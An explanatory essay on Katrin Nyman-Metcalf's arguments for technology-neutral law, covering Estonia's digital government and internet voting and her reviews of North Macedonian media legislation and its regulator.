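# Katrin Nyman-Metcalf on technology-neutral law, drafting ICT legislation abroad, and AI

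## Who is Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, and what is technology-neutral law?

Katrin Nyman-Metcalf is an Estonian-Swedish legal scholar who works on communications law and the legal side of digital government. She teaches at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and advises governments through the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that helps states move their administration online. Her central claim is that law should be technology-neutral, meaning that it should regulate what people do and what they put at risk, whatever technology they use. She cites Estonia, where people can deal with every public authority electronically and parliament has passed few laws specifically for that purpose. She has made the same argument when advising on legislative drafting abroad and, more recently, in the debate on artificial intelligence.

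### Career

Nyman-Metcalf was born in Stockholm in 1963 and served as State Secretary of the Estonian government-in-exile from 1990 to 1992. She earned her doctorate at Uppsala University in Sweden in 1999 with a thesis on space law. Her research interest is how law and technology meet, including in outer space, IT and communications, according to the International Institute of Communications' profile *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf (Dr)*. Most of her consultancy concerns information and communication technology (ICT) law, which includes telecommunications and its regulators. She regularly analyses media and communications legislation for bodies such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the European Commission. She has also worked on setting up regulatory systems and on professional training, especially in societies coming out of conflict.

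The number of countries she has worked in is a little uncertain. An undated speaker biography, *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf*, on the website of an annual human rights conference in Estonia, puts it at more than 40. That count is probably from before 2018, because the biography calls her professor and head of TalTech's chair of law and technology, whereas the e-Governance Conference's *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf* (2018) calls her a visiting professor. The number today is probably higher.

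Her titles have changed several times since. She is an adjunct professor at TalTech and chairs an international relations committee of the European Space Agency, according to Salzburg Global Seminar's profile *Katrin Nyman-Metcalf*, last updated in May 2025. At the e-Governance Academy she has been head of research, programme director and senior expert on legal framework. Her most recent title, "eGA Partner", appears in the Academy's March 2026 yearbook, *Digital Governance in Practice 2026* by Astok, Burba and colleagues.

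Her main texts on law and technology, in order, are these (some of the later ones drop the hyphen from her name):

- *Legislative drafting challenges in communications regulation* (2013), a journal article on what convergence, globalisation and new media culture mean for people who draft communications law.
- *E-governance in law and by law* (2014), a book chapter that goes through the areas of law that digital government touches and argues against writing many special laws for it.
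- Two co-authored chapters in Kerikmäe and Rull's *The Future of Law and eTechnologies* (2016), one on software agents that protect people from internet scams, the other on usability in smart contracts.
- *Drafting e-governance* (2017), a journal article on digital government as a new reality for legislative drafters.
- *How to build e-governance in a digital society* (2019), an account of the Estonian system and its legal basis, written with other countries in mind.
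- *AI in society* (2026), an essay on artificial intelligence in public administration and on which decisions to keep with humans.

Nyman-Metcalf's TalTech colleague Tanel Kerikmäe edited both books. He was the sole editor of *Regulating eTechnologies in the European Union* (2014), which contains her chapter, and he edited the 2016 volume with Addi Rull. The 2019 article reuses whole passages of the 2014 chapter, including the passage on special laws, so a point that appears in both is the same argument reprinted.

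### Neutral rules and principle-based rules

Technology-neutral law regulates the use and effects of technology without naming or favouring a particular one. The idea came into European Union law through telecommunications. Fixed telephone, cable and mobile networks used to have separate rules, but the Framework Directive of 2002 had regulators apply the same competition-law tests to all of them. Nyman-Metcalf applies the idea well beyond networks. For instance, she writes in her 2014 chapter that the content of personal data should determine how much protection it gets, and that the technology should matter no more than the colour of the paper.

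Principle-based rules state the result or value that the law is meant to secure and leave the technical means open. It is easy to treat this idea and technology neutrality as one, and Nyman-Metcalf does so herself. She writes in the same chapter that the law "should focus on the result to be obtained", the issue at hand, rather than on the technology. Her sentence describes principle-based rules in its first half and technology neutrality in its second.

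A pair of invented clauses makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a statute deals with how people sign an application for a building permit:

> *Clause A.* The applicant shall sign the form with an identity card inserted in a card reader.
>
> *Clause B.* The applicant shall sign the form by a means that identifies the applicant and reveals any later change to the form.

Clause A names a technology, while clause B names a function. Suppose telephone operators begin to offer an identity that sits on a phone's SIM card and needs no card reader, as happened in Estonia. Under clause A, nobody can use it for a building permit until parliament amends the statute. Under clause B, people can use it at once, provided that it identifies the signer and reveals changes. But an agency, or in the end a court, has to decide whether it meets those conditions, which is a decision clause A doesn't require.

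Clause B follows Nyman-Metcalf's treatment of signatures. In 2014 she argued that whether a legal system accepts a signature should depend on whether it can authenticate something, with the main concern being how open it is to interference or alteration. To show that form is a poor guide, she borrows an example from the legal scholar Minyan Wang: an American court accepted an exchange of telegrams as signatures in 1869, but another rejected a fax in 1996 on the grounds that it was only chirps and beeps.

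Technology-neutral law must still sometimes describe technology. No law needs to define a pen, but the validity of a digital signature may depend on the device and codes that produce it. Nyman-Metcalf accepts that the law must then explain what a digital signature is and how to make one. So even on her account, neutrality reaches a limit as early as the point where people identify themselves to the state.

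Clause B is both neutral and principle-based. If it had a second sentence, such as "The means shall record the time of signature to the second, complete the check within five seconds and keep the record for ten years", it would still name no product and favour none, but it would be quite detailed and leave an engineer much less room. A rule can therefore be neutral without being principle-based. The reverse is also possible. "Identity cards shall be adequately secure" sets an open standard but ties it to one device. In practice, detail tends to make a rule less neutral, because a figure like five seconds is usually one that today's equipment can meet.

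The European Union's debate over net neutrality was about how far network operators may treat some internet traffic better than other traffic. According to *Intermedia*, the journal of the International Institute of Communications, regulators from 2009 were allowed but not required to intervene over the quality of service on public networks. In 2013 the Commission proposed to define which commercial and technical practices operators could engage in, an approach that *Intermedia* calls "micro-regulation". The objection was to how detailed the rules would be, though a list of permitted practices can still be neutral between networks if it applies to cable and mobile operators alike.

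SCL's *The 'Future-proof' Communications Bill* (2009), on plans for new British legislation, sensibly says that the drafter must first find principles that will last and can then apply them in a technology-neutral way. The second step depends on the first, because leaving out the names of technologies does not show which principles will outlive the present market. The article also warns against assuming that future-proofing is a good thing at all.

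In her 2019 article, Nyman-Metcalf writes that laws should deal with the kind of service or transaction at issue, or with what the data are and how sensitive they are, and should do so "in a technology-neutral manner". Secondary legislation, meaning regulations made under a statute, can still contain a good deal of technical detail. Estonia puts its detailed rules on connecting databases there, and she describes this as a conscious choice, because such rules have to change when the technology does.

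### The Estonian system

Estonia emerged from a long occupation at the start of the 1990s with its economy and administration in ruins. It could not hope to build a public service like those of its Scandinavian neighbours within a reasonable time, so its politicians and officials turned to digital government. The system's architects like to say that Estonia did this because it had no resources. The government went paperless in 2000.

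Nyman-Metcalf reserves the word e-governance for systems that let people carry out transactions online and let public databases exchange data. Putting forms and information on websites, as many states have done, is not enough. Estonia has a separate mechanism for each of the two conditions.

People need a way to prove who they are when they make transactions. Everyone in Estonia has an 11-digit personal identification code for life. Children receive it at birth, and immigrants receive it when they move to the country. Adults must also have an identity card, which comes with a four-digit secret number for logging in to services and a five-digit one for signing. The card works with a reader that cost about ten euros in 2019, though banks often gave readers away. Mobile-ID does the same from a phone's SIM card for about one euro a month. Smart-ID also runs on a phone, but in 2019 it did not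 yet work for every transaction.

Using electronic services is voluntary, but every card comes with the ability to use them, so nobody has to apply for it. In the early years, most people logged in to public services through their bank, because the state and the banks had agreed to accept each other's identification. Most people now use the state's card for banking.

According to Nyman-Metcalf, the card and its codes give access to data, such as a person's medical and tax records, that stay in the databases of the authorities responsible for them. She says people commonly but wrongly believe that the card itself holds these records.

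X-Road is a data exchange layer that connects those databases. An authority that needs a fact queries the database that already holds it and doesn't need to keep a copy, so Estonia has no single central store of personal data. Agreements between authorities limit who may see which type of data, and permission goes to named individuals. Officials must identify themselves with the same kind of card everyone else carries before they can look anything up, so there is no "ministry computer", as Nyman-Metcalf puts it, on which whoever sits down can read the files.

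With this in place, the state can follow the once-only principle, under which a person never has to give the authorities the same information twice. Estonia's Public Information Act supports this principle by prohibiting authorities from setting up a database to collect information that another public database already holds. Nyman-Metcalf thinks this improves security as well as convenience, since every request for data and every transfer between offices can lead to a leak or a mistake.

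She illustrates what linked databases make possible with the support Estonia pays to pensioners who live alone. The registers show who draws a pension and whether anyone else is registered at the address, so the state can pay the support without an application. Anyone who does not receive it but feels entitled to it can still apply.

Her argument relies most on the system's log, which records each time an authority looks at a person's data. The person can see on the state portal which authority looked and when, and may ask it to explain why. The authority can trace the access to the individual official. Paper files offer nothing comparable, which is why Nyman-Metcalf rejects the usual view that more efficiency means less privacy. In 2019 she even wrote that there is "no risk" of officials looking out of curiosity when they know they may have to explain themselves.

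That is too strong, though the newer evidence tends to support her. In the yearbook by Astok and colleagues, Federico Plantera describes the current version of the log, the Data Tracker, which also shows the stated purpose of each query. He quotes Maarja Kirss of the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate, who remembers "lots of cases" fifteen years ago in which officials, even police officers, looked people up out of curiosity. Such cases are now rare. Fines are typically only around €100, and Plantera attributes the deterrent effect to exposure.

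This is one official's memory, without case numbers, published in the yearbook of an organisation that is helping Ukraine build a similar system. X-Road had its own government regulation by 2008, so the snooping that Kirss remembers took place when the databases were already linked, and linking them did not stop it. The log that residents can read may have stopped it, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also came into force during that period, in 2018, and we can't separate their effects from her account alone.

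In her 2026 essay, however, Nyman-Metcalf writes that most X-Road queries were automated even before AI, with machines updating the databases. Officials who identify themselves before opening a file, and may later have to explain why they opened it, make only a minority of the queries.

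## Why does she want few special laws for digital government?

Governments that plan to move their services online often ask Estonia for a copy of its e-governance legislation, but Estonia has little to send. Nyman-Metcalf writes in her 2014 chapter that a sign of success "is actually the absence of special laws". In her view, digital government should be part of ordinary government, covered by the statutes that already deal with taxes, schools or building permits.

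She thinks a state has to change some of its laws to go digital. For each service, she first asks whether existing law leaves a gap that interpretation can't fill. If a statute requires a "document", officials can read the word to include an electronic file, and parliament doesn't have to change the law. If a statute requires a decision on blue paper or underlining in red ink, two examples from her 2019 article, parliament has to amend it. She turns to new rules last, when doing something electronically is so different that the old rules leave out something important. Many states instead start with the IT department and bring in lawyers late, and the lawyers are then tempted to write rules as complicated as the technology.

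### Parallel systems

Nyman-Metcalf warns that special laws create parallel systems, and she seems to have in mind results like the one in this invented example. A country's Building Act gives an authority thirty days to decide on a permit, and parliament passes an Electronic Permits Act with the same deadline for online applications. Parliament later shortens the deadline in the Building Act to twenty days but forgets to amend the other act. If two neighbours then apply for the same permit on the same day, the one who applies on paper is entitled to a decision ten days sooner than the one who applies online.

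She also uses "parallel" for a digital service that only enthusiasts use, while the paper routine continues beside it at full cost. Special laws explain this less convincingly. People stay with paper because the internet is slow or expensive, they lack the skills, or they don't trust the service, and she discusses all of these reasons herself. In 2012, Estonians submitted over 94% of their tax declarations electronically. She mentions that people who do so get refunds several months earlier, an incentive that a state with a badly written e-tax law could also offer.

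Her evidence on the legal side is rather thin. She cites a French ordinance and a Polish act, both from 2005, as laws that deal only with fairly basic uses of technology in administration, but she doesn't show that either produced a parallel regime. The best example may be Estonia, which adopted a separate statute on databases in 1997. Parliament later repealed it, and the main provisions, such as how an authority creates or closes a database, are now in the Public Information Act. Estonia therefore still has special rules on databases, but no separate law for them. Much of her argument is about where to put such rules rather than whether to have them.

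### Obsolete rules and locked-in technology

Nyman-Metcalf objects to technical detail because a very specific law quickly becomes obsolete, and because too much technical regulation can lock in a technology and stifle innovation. An obsolete rule no longer covers what people do. In *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* (2013), Edgar Whitley gives the example of rules on intercepting e-mail that refer to the packets mail servers send one another, which work badly once most people read their mail in a web browser. A rule that locks in a technology, such as the invented clause that required a card reader, is a problem because it still works and so keeps people tied to that technology.

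She also warns in her 2014 chapter that too little regulation can leave harmful gaps, and she concedes that keeping law and technology in step is much easier in theory than in practice.

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that general wording can also cause lock-in. His example is the American Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Jake Linford (2016) summarises and answers the argument in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*. On Greenberg's view, a statute built to last preserves the norms of the year in which Congress passed it. It treats a new technology like the old one, even though the new one may cost authors less and benefit the public more. Legislators who believe that a neutral law needs no updating also leave the hard cases to the courts, and the results are difficult to predict.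 Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet judges found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems differed in design.

Linford accepts most of this but doubts Greenberg's remedy of listing categories of technology in the statute, because a list has an unclear boundary around every item, while a general rule has only one. This is a good reply, and it helps Nyman-Metcalf, who also argues against specific statutes, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. When technical rules go out of date, somebody at least has to review whether they are still right. In her two texts, Nyman-Metcalf proposes nothing that would prompt a similar review of statutes worded to last.

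The more familiar complaint is that neutral wording is vague. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops treats this as a trade-off. He argues that legislation should avoid mentioning specific technologies as far as it must to last, provided it still gives people enough legal certainty. The right balance depends partly on how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need that certainty. His remedies include legislation at several levels and a mix of abstract and concrete rules, evaluated periodically. Estonia's rules on connecting databases fit this pattern, with broad provisions in the statute and details in regulations.

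Nyman-Metcalf has an answer to the complaint about vagueness, though the certainty comes from the detailed regulations rather than the neutral statute. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) describes a smaller remedy. When a rule specifies only a result, small companies may have to guess what equipment will achieve it, so some regulations give examples of suitable technologies.

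### Content, form and quantity

Her fourth reason is that the sensitivity of data depends mostly on its content, so data on paper and data on computers don't need separate privacy laws. This is the reason behind her remark about the colour of the paper.

The word "mostly" matters because Nyman-Metcalf already accepted in 2014 that automated processing uses quantities of information that were practically irrelevant when people had to go through them by hand. Her 2019 article adds face recognition and the possibility that combined data can reveal something sensitive that nobody would have worked out manually. An official learns almost nothing from a single parking record, for instance, but five years of records may show that the driver visits a cancer clinic every third Tuesday. A drafter who applies the content test to one record at a time will pass every record and miss the sensitive pattern.

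Her solution is to identify the new risk and legislate for that, as she thinks the General Data Protection Regulation does. She also points out that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has separate articles on privacy and data protection. Legislating for new risks is a sensible exception to her principle, but a large one. The Regulation is a long special law on data processing, and it covers paper records only if they belong to a filing system, so the form of the data still matters to some extent. Her principle remains useful against the narrower mistake of assuming that a record needs more protection simply because it is electronic.

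### What a digital signature needs from the law

A person can put the same signature on a contract to sell a house and on a Christmas card. The consequences differ because property law attaches requirements and effects to the contract and none to the card. The law has rarely had to define a signature, since everyone recognises one. Nyman-Metcalf, citing Minyan Wang, observes that lawyers need a definition only when a signature appears outside its usual context.

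Some electronic signatures hardly need special laws. A scanned signature, or one written on a courier's screen, is still a picture of handwriting, and people can judge it much as they would a signature in ink. It is rarely very secure, but it is adequate for confirming the delivery of a parcel.

A digital signature, by contrast, is a code that the signer's device computes from the document using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that this private key produced the code and that nobody has altered the document since. The calculation doesn't show whose key it is, so a certification authority has to issue a certificate that ties the key to a named person. Ülle Madise and Priit Vinkel, in *Internet Voting in Estonia* (2014), describe how the Estonian identity card does this, with a separate private key and certificate for each of its two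 PINs.

Nyman-Metcalf accepts a legal definition here because nobody could get from the ordinary meaning of "signature" to this arrangement by interpretation alone. The law also has to specify who may certify a digital signature and give digital signatures the same force as handwritten ones. Otherwise, a party who regrets a contract could argue that nobody ever signed it. Courts have disagreed about such questions when they had no legislation to follow, and she thinks legislators may have to guide them even in common law countries, where judges have a greater role in making law. Her models are a 1999 European Union directive, since replaced, and a 2001 United Nations model law. Both have "electronic signatures" in their titles, although their definitions fit digital signatures better.

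Chris Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complains that people who recommend technology neutrality use the term in several different senses. A rule can be neutral because it names no technology, or because it treats paper and electronic transactions alike. The rule that a digital signature counts as much as an ink one is neutral only in the second sense, because it names a technology.

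Nyman-Metcalf's test is whether a signature can authenticate something, which explains why handwritten and digital signatures should be treated alike. But authentication comes in degrees. Selling a house requires stronger authentication than accepting a parcel, so someone still has to decide how strong it must be for each transaction. Estonia largely avoids that decision by giving everyone one strong digital identity for everything.

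Whitley argues that lawyers want neutral wording because it promises certainty, but that such wording fails to address discontinuous technological change. One of his examples is zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a single fact about themselves, such as being over eighteen, without disclosing anything else. Neutral wording covered Mobile-ID because the telephone did the same job as the card, but a zero-knowledge proof does a different job. A rule that calls for "a means that identifies the applicant" would exclude it without naming any technology, because the drafter assumed that the authority needs to know who is asking. The authority probably does need to know this for a building permit, but it doesn't need to know it to check that somebody is old enough to buy alcohol.

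Nyman-Metcalf's exceptions address this problem only after people notice that the old rule leaves out something relevant. Under her approach, parliament should then write a new rule. This doesn't help the drafter foresee the problem, though it is hard to think of an approach that would.

### The internet voting judgment

Estonia's constitution requires elections to be free, general, uniform, direct and secret, and has no special provision on internet voting. Before the 2005 local elections, parliament amended the election act so that people who voted online during the advance polls could change their vote as often as they liked. Only the last online vote would count, and a paper ballot cast during the advance polls would override it. Parliament allowed these changes because the state can't see who is with a person voting at home.

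The President refused to promulgate the act. Parliament passed it again unamended on 28 June. On 12 July the President asked the Supreme Court of Estonia to declare it unconstitutional, arguing that the right to change a vote gave online voters an advantage over everyone else, so elections would no longer be uniform.

The court's *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-13-05*, of 1 September 2005, upheld the act. According to Madise and Vinkel, the judges reasoned that however often people changed their vote, only one counted, and it weighed no more than a paper vote. Everyone also had equal legal access to online voting, because the identity card was mandatory. The judges accepted that some people couldn't vote online in practice and that this could be seen as an infringement of equality. But the constitution didn't require absolute equality in practice, and the aims of raising turnout and modernising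 elections justified the measure. They also held that the right to vote again protected voters, because people who had voted under pressure could change their vote later, which gave others less reason to pressure them. The judges found no equally effective alternative, since punishing the offender afterwards would not restore the vote.

Nyman-Metcalf describes the case as one about "one person, one vote", which is a little narrow because the President complained about unequal advantages. The case still supports her view, because the court applied principles written for paper ballots to a new voting method, and nobody had to amend the constitution.

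It also shows how much those principles depended on a special rule. The right to vote again reassured the judges about freedom and secrecy, but paper voting has no equivalent. If someone casts several paper ballots, all of them are invalid. The election act therefore had to treat the two methods differently to protect the same freedom.

The principle of secrecy also changed somewhat. Estonians had traditionally understood it as both a right and a duty to vote alone in a booth. Supporters of online voting read it as a means to a free vote rather than an end in itself. Madise and Vinkel favour this reading, but they also quote the scholar Buchstein, who sees mandatory secrecy as a way for citizens to bind themselves against pressure and corruption. On his opposing view, the state, not the individual voter, is responsible for providing secrecy. Both readings are respectable, and describing Estonia's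 choice between them as "applying an existing principle" can make it sound more automatic than it was.

The rules on online voting have since become more detailed. In 2011, almost a quarter of votes were cast online, and at the end of 2012 parliament created a separate electronic voting committee and required a test and an audit of the system before each use. From 2015, the rules also required that voters be able to check that the central server had stored their vote correctly. By 2025, the National Electoral Committee was deciding by resolution which operating systems the voting application would support, and the Supreme Court of Estonia rejected a complaint against that resolution.

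Estonia regulates all of this through its general election acts rather than a separate statute on internet voting, but it still has special rules. Some are open-ended, as Nyman-Metcalf recommends. For example, ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections* explains that the committee may decide not to start online voting if it cannot ensure that the system is secure and reliable. Other rules set out detailed technical requirements.

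### A new type of rule?

Tanel Kerikmäe and Pawan Kumar Dutt take a rather different view in *Conceptualization of Emerging Legal Framework of E-Regulation in the European Union*, also in the 2014 volume. They share Nyman-Metcalf's dislike of technical detail and prefer relying on principles to passing an endless flow of new acts, one for each technical possibility. But they regard e-regulation, by which they mean legal acts on any field that can be run electronically, as a new type of rule, whereas she wants to absorb it into the existing types.

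Kerikmäe and Dutt propose a new kind of rule that would be partly undetermined. The legislator would pass a basic act, and later decisions could widen its scope as long as they did not damage its original goal. Ordinary regulations that a government makes under a statute have to stay within the statute's scope. Decisions that widen the scope move power away from parliament, and Nyman-Metcalf's approach has the advantage of not requiring this. Kerikmäe and Dutt do see some danger here, since they insist on a clear link to constitutional law and wonder whether open rules would give judges too much power.

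The disagreement probably stems largely from the different legal systems they have in mind. She is thinking of a single state that can review and amend its own statutes. They write about the European Union, whose member states differ greatly in digital capacity and have no common building act or tax code to which the EU could add a rule. Kerikmäe's introduction to the volume describes technologically neutral regulation as a "mission impossible at least for a while" because of that digital divide. In their joint chapter, he and Dutt call neutrality "a beautiful and simplified illusion" and a goal rather than a principle.

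Sam Wrigley (2025), in *Bring in the Sceptics*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Even if a law sets only a result and leaves the means open, its drafters base their idea of the result on the society and technology they know. They may unintentionally make the result easier to reach with some technologies than with others.

This objection applies to Nyman-Metcalf's own starting point. She treats secure identification as a prerequisite for digital government, and in 2014 she blamed identity theft largely on ideological opposition to "proper identification systems", citing Britain. But the British had argued for years over whether the state should have such a system, and parliament abolished the national identity card in 2010. A statute that requires "secure identification" without specifying the means is still far easier to comply with in a country where everyone has a number and a card.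 Her exceptions, which cover when to add a technical definition to a general rule, don't help a drafter much in noticing that the general rule already favours one kind of system.

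## How does she advise countries to draft ICT law and set up regulators?

Nyman-Metcalf has no model statute to offer governments that want to go digital. Her advice is mostly about how to go through the laws they already have. She doesn't number the steps, but her 2014 chapter and her 2019 article together come to roughly this:

1. Involve lawyers from the start. Nyman-Metcalf complains that even meetings about the legal framework consist mostly of technical people.
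2. Search existing law for wording that makes no sense electronically, such as a duty to raise one's right hand. The search has to be wide, from criminal procedure and competition law to the internal regulations of ministries.
3. For each obstacle, ask whether officials and courts can deal with it by interpretation.
4. If they can't, amend the general law on the subject. Write a new rule only as a last resort.
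5. Put technical detail in secondary legislation.
6. Settle which public body may direct which.

She thinks the main question in practice is often who can tell whom what to do, and cites Palestine and Sri Lanka as examples. Suppose a tax office needs addresses from a population register that belongs to another ministry and stores them in an unsuitable format. Neither body outranks the other, so neither can order the other to change its system. Better software won't help, because somebody needs the legal power to decide.

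### Estonia's database rules

Estonia merged a special law into a general one when it moved its main database rules into the Public Information Act. Each authority still decides most things about its own database.

Nyman Metcalf dates the repeal of the 1997 act to 2002, but 2008 seems more likely. The security regulation she cites under the Public Information Act took effect in January 2008, and the X-Road regulation followed in May.

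Whichever date is correct, a special act on databases was in force when the Estonian government went paperless in 2000. Her statement that Estonia designed its legal system "from the start" with as few special rules as possible is therefore slightly oversimplified. A country that is now where Estonia was in 1997 might reasonably start with a special act and absorb it into general law later, once officials know which provisions they need, but her advice doesn't really allow for this.

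### The communications regulator and other authorities

In the 2014 chapter, Nyman-Metcalf begins her account of the communications regulator with the fact that companies can't all build their own networks. A new telephone company can't succeed unless it can use existing lines and its customers can call everyone else's. The companies should negotiate access and interconnection (the linking of their networks) among themselves, but the regulator steps in if they fail to agree. It may also set or monitor tariffs.

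Under a universal service obligation, everyone must be able to get the service at all times and at an affordable price. The provider may recover only its real costs and a reasonable profit. Dominant firms may face further duties, such as accepting competitors as customers or not using income from one service to subsidise another.

Regulation interferes with private business, so she insists that the law give the regulator a clear mandate. The regulator's work matters more as a state moves online, because people then reach their government through private internet providers. They may lose access to public services if their provider fails or their connection is too slow or too expensive. She asks whether public e-services should have priority on the network, with other users paying more to keep the cost of those services down, but leaves the question open.

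The communications regulator deals with companies, while the authority she recommends for coordinating e-governance deals with other public bodies. This authority should be able to adopt the common rules for digital government and make sure they are followed. She also wants its powers set out in law, to avoid disputes. A data protection authority checks how public bodies and companies handle personal data. In Estonia, the data protection inspectorate reacts if an official's access to someone's data looks unusual.

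She writes little about independence in these two texts. She mentions that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority for data protection, but in 2014 she doesn't discuss whether the communications regulator should be independent of the government. She asks for the coordinating authority to have clear powers, which may be enough for a body that carries out government policy. Leaving out independence is a real omission for a communications regulator, especially where the state owns one of the companies it regulates. She gives her views on independence in her legal reviews for the OSCE.

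### The Macedonian media law

Media law and ICT law have moved closer together because telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet have been converging. Nyman-Metcalf's 2013 article in the *International Journal of Legislative Drafting and Law Reform* deals partly with this convergence, and TalTech's library files it under freedom of expression and freedom of the press. That year, the OSCE asked her to review a draft media law in Macedonia, now North Macedonia.

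In *Legal Analysis of the Draft Law on Media and Audiovisual Media Services* (2013), she objected mainly to provisions requiring newspapers and websites to register. She wanted them deleted completely because tax and business law already required any registration the state could legitimately demand, and even a light additional duty could discourage people from publishing.

Much of the rest applies her usual drafting advice article by article. The draft was very long, and she wanted to move details such as the layout of the licence application into the regulator's own acts. She also found formal requirements of the kind that hinder digital government, including an official stamp for the regulator and many notarised documents for applicants.

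Her objection to registration can be reconciled with technology neutrality. The draft put all "media publishers" under common rules, and she complained that it imposed rules meant for broadcasting on print and the web. One of her reasons for treating broadcasters differently is that they use limited frequencies, so one station can keep another off the air. A technology-neutral law can take account of this difference in effects. Her other reason, the traditional belief that broadcasting is especially important to society, is weaker, since a popular website can have a larger audience than a local television station.

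She thought the rules on the regulator, the Agency for Audio and Audiovisual Media Services, were generally in line with European standards, but she had several reservations:

- The members of its council would serve for nine years and its director for eight. She proposed four or five years, renewable once, and wanted council members to leave at different times so that the council would not lose all its experience at once.
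- Civil society had too small a part in appointments, so the agency might end up too close to the government. She wanted a guaranteed role for it.
- The agency would get money from the fee that the public pays for public broadcasting. She wanted broadcasters to pay for it instead, at least in part.

The last recommendation is debatable. A Council of Europe expert approved of using the public's fee, but she replied that the public broadcaster needed the money. She also describes the regulator as working with commercial broadcasters "for their benefit", an odd description of a body that should be independent of them.

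In *Comments on the Second Draft of the Draft Law on Media* (2013), she reports that by July the government had deleted the article on registering print publishers and somewhat shortened the terms of office. It had not changed the agency's funding or given civil society a larger role in appointments. She would have preferred a complete rewrite into a much shorter law that dealt only with audiovisual services.

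The government then split the draft into two acts. The *Law on Audio and Audiovisual Media Services* covers only broadcasters, on-demand services and network operators, which is close to what she wanted. But the *Law on Media*, as published in the official journal, still provided for registers of print publishers and electronic publications. *Second Draft of the New Media Legislation Set for Public Discussion* (Manevski, 2013) reports that journalists' and media organisations regarded the split as merely technical and asked the government to withdraw both acts. Parliament adopted them anyway, but in January 2014 it excluded websites from monitoring and regulation (Manevski, 2014, *Changes to Act on Audio and Audiovisual Services*).

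Dunja Mijatović, the OSCE's representative on media freedom, called the results "good laws" in February 2014 and said they incorporated most of her office's substantive comments (OSCE, 2014). Her assessment was too favorable about the regulator, because in 2017 council members still served a single seven-year term and the public's broadcasting fee still helped fund the agency.

In *AAAVMS Seeks Respect for the Laws and Rule of Law* (2015), the agency insisted that it was an independent regulatory authority and pointed out that six different bodies proposed the members of its council. The Peace Institute's *Monitoring EU Guidelines in Macedonia* (2015) rated the agency's work as efficient by formal and quantitative criteria, but found that it fell short in applying the law and protecting media pluralism. SafeJournalists (2017), a journalists' network, called the agency heavily politicised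 and partisan.

A new reform proposal contained much of what Nyman Metcalf had asked for in 2013. Council members could serve two five-year terms, candidates would apply in an open competition, and the broadcasting fee would be abolished. In *Analysis of the Draft Law Amending the Macedonian Law* (2017) she approved of these changes, but warned that it is difficult to prevent political interference "through legal drafting alone".

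Parliament passed the reform in December 2018. It required a two-thirds majority to appoint the council, including most members of parliament from minority communities. Nyman-Metcalf welcomed the requirement for minority support in *Analysis of the Law (248/2018) Amending the Macedonian Law* (2019) because it could increase trust between communities.

Parliament then put off the appointments, and the European Commission complained about the delay, according to the news agency MIA. Parliament appointed a new council on 24 June 2025, according to *New AVMU Council Constituted* (2025). The two-thirds rule makes it harder for one party to fill the council with its supporters, but it may have contributed to the delay because it also lets other parties block every candidate. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) still notes concerns about the regulator's financial independence.

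### Broad rules and weak institutions

Moving detail out of statutes can be a problem if the regulator is not independent, as the Macedonian case suggests. In her first review, Nyman-Metcalf complained that the draft left very little to the agency's discretion, but she also warned that the agency might be too close to the government. If it was, a shorter statute would have let a regulator under government influence write more of the rules. A critique of the law on the website of APC, an international network of civil society groups, also said that penalties could depend on arbitrary decisions by the agency's director.

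In 2019 she advised using by-laws where possible to avoid further amendments to the audiovisual law. Parliament had amended it six times by the end of 2017, including four times in 2014, and the text had become hard to read. But some of the amendments concerned who held power. In July 2014, parliament took one of the Association of Journalists' two seats on the public broadcaster's council and gave it to a newer association that many regard as pro-government, as Manevski (2014) describes in *New addenda to the Law on audio and audiovisual media services*. Parliament used a shortened procedure and held no public consultation. If a government regulation had allocated the seats, the government could have made the change without asking parliament.

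Broad rules also give courts more power, since judges have to decide what the rules mean. In North Macedonia, 21% of the public rated the independence of courts and judges as fairly or very good in 2026, down from 28% a year earlier, according to surveys cited by the European Commission. These surveys measure perception, and the courts may be more or less independent than people think. Still, a broadcaster that distrusts the courts will probably prefer a precise rule to a principle that a judge has to interpret.

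Nyman-Metcalf replies in her 2014 chapter that organisational structures must fit the country, and that each country can choose the legal form that suits it. She applied this in 2017, when she left it to people who knew Macedonia well to judge whether the open competition would attract too many unsuitable candidates. Her reply is sensible, but it doesn't help a drafter decide which details are safe to move out of the statute.

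In her reviews, she asked for less detail in some places and more in others. The 2013 draft contained almost nothing on how a broadcaster could challenge the loss of its licence in court, and she asked for more. She also wanted the law to make clear that sanctions start with something mild, such as a warning, and that the regulator may revoke a licence only in extreme cases.

This suggests a rule that she doesn't state. A statute can leave technical matters such as application forms to the regulator, but it should specify in some detail who appoints the regulator, who pays for it and what penalties it can impose. This rule would not have made parliament fill the empty council, but it would let a drafter shorten a statute without giving a captured regulator more power over the media.

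### The problem of copying Estonia

Nyman Metcalf writes that other countries need some form of electronic identification, but they don't have to copy Estonia's. Still, she thinks Estonia may be an easier model to follow than a country with a long history of wealth and stability, and that states with little to lose can skip stages that others went through.

However, she attributes Estonia's success partly to things that a drafter can't supply, such as a well-educated population and politicians willing to take risks. Estonia is also small, with about 1.4 million people at the time of her 2019 article. Madise and Vinkel mention that some commentators consider its size an important reason it could introduce something as new as internet voting.

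The point about having little to lose also counts against her advice, because a ministry that employs several hundred people to maintain a working paper register has a lot to lose. It may well resist a coordinating authority, whatever powers the law gives that authority. Her list of steps should still be useful in such a country, but deciding who may direct whom will probably be a political fight, and better drafting won't do much to win it.

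The e-Governance Academy, where she has held several posts, says in *Developing legal frameworks for digital governance* that it reviews gaps in governments' legislation, helps with drafting, and provides training. This gives her a professional interest in the idea that countries need legal advice before they go digital, though hardly in the idea that they need few new laws. The Academy's description of its services is not evidence of how well they work. The Macedonian case is more informative, because other organisations followed what happened to the regulator. Parliament took more than five years to adopt much of what she had recommended for the regulator, and then another six and a half years to appoint a new council.

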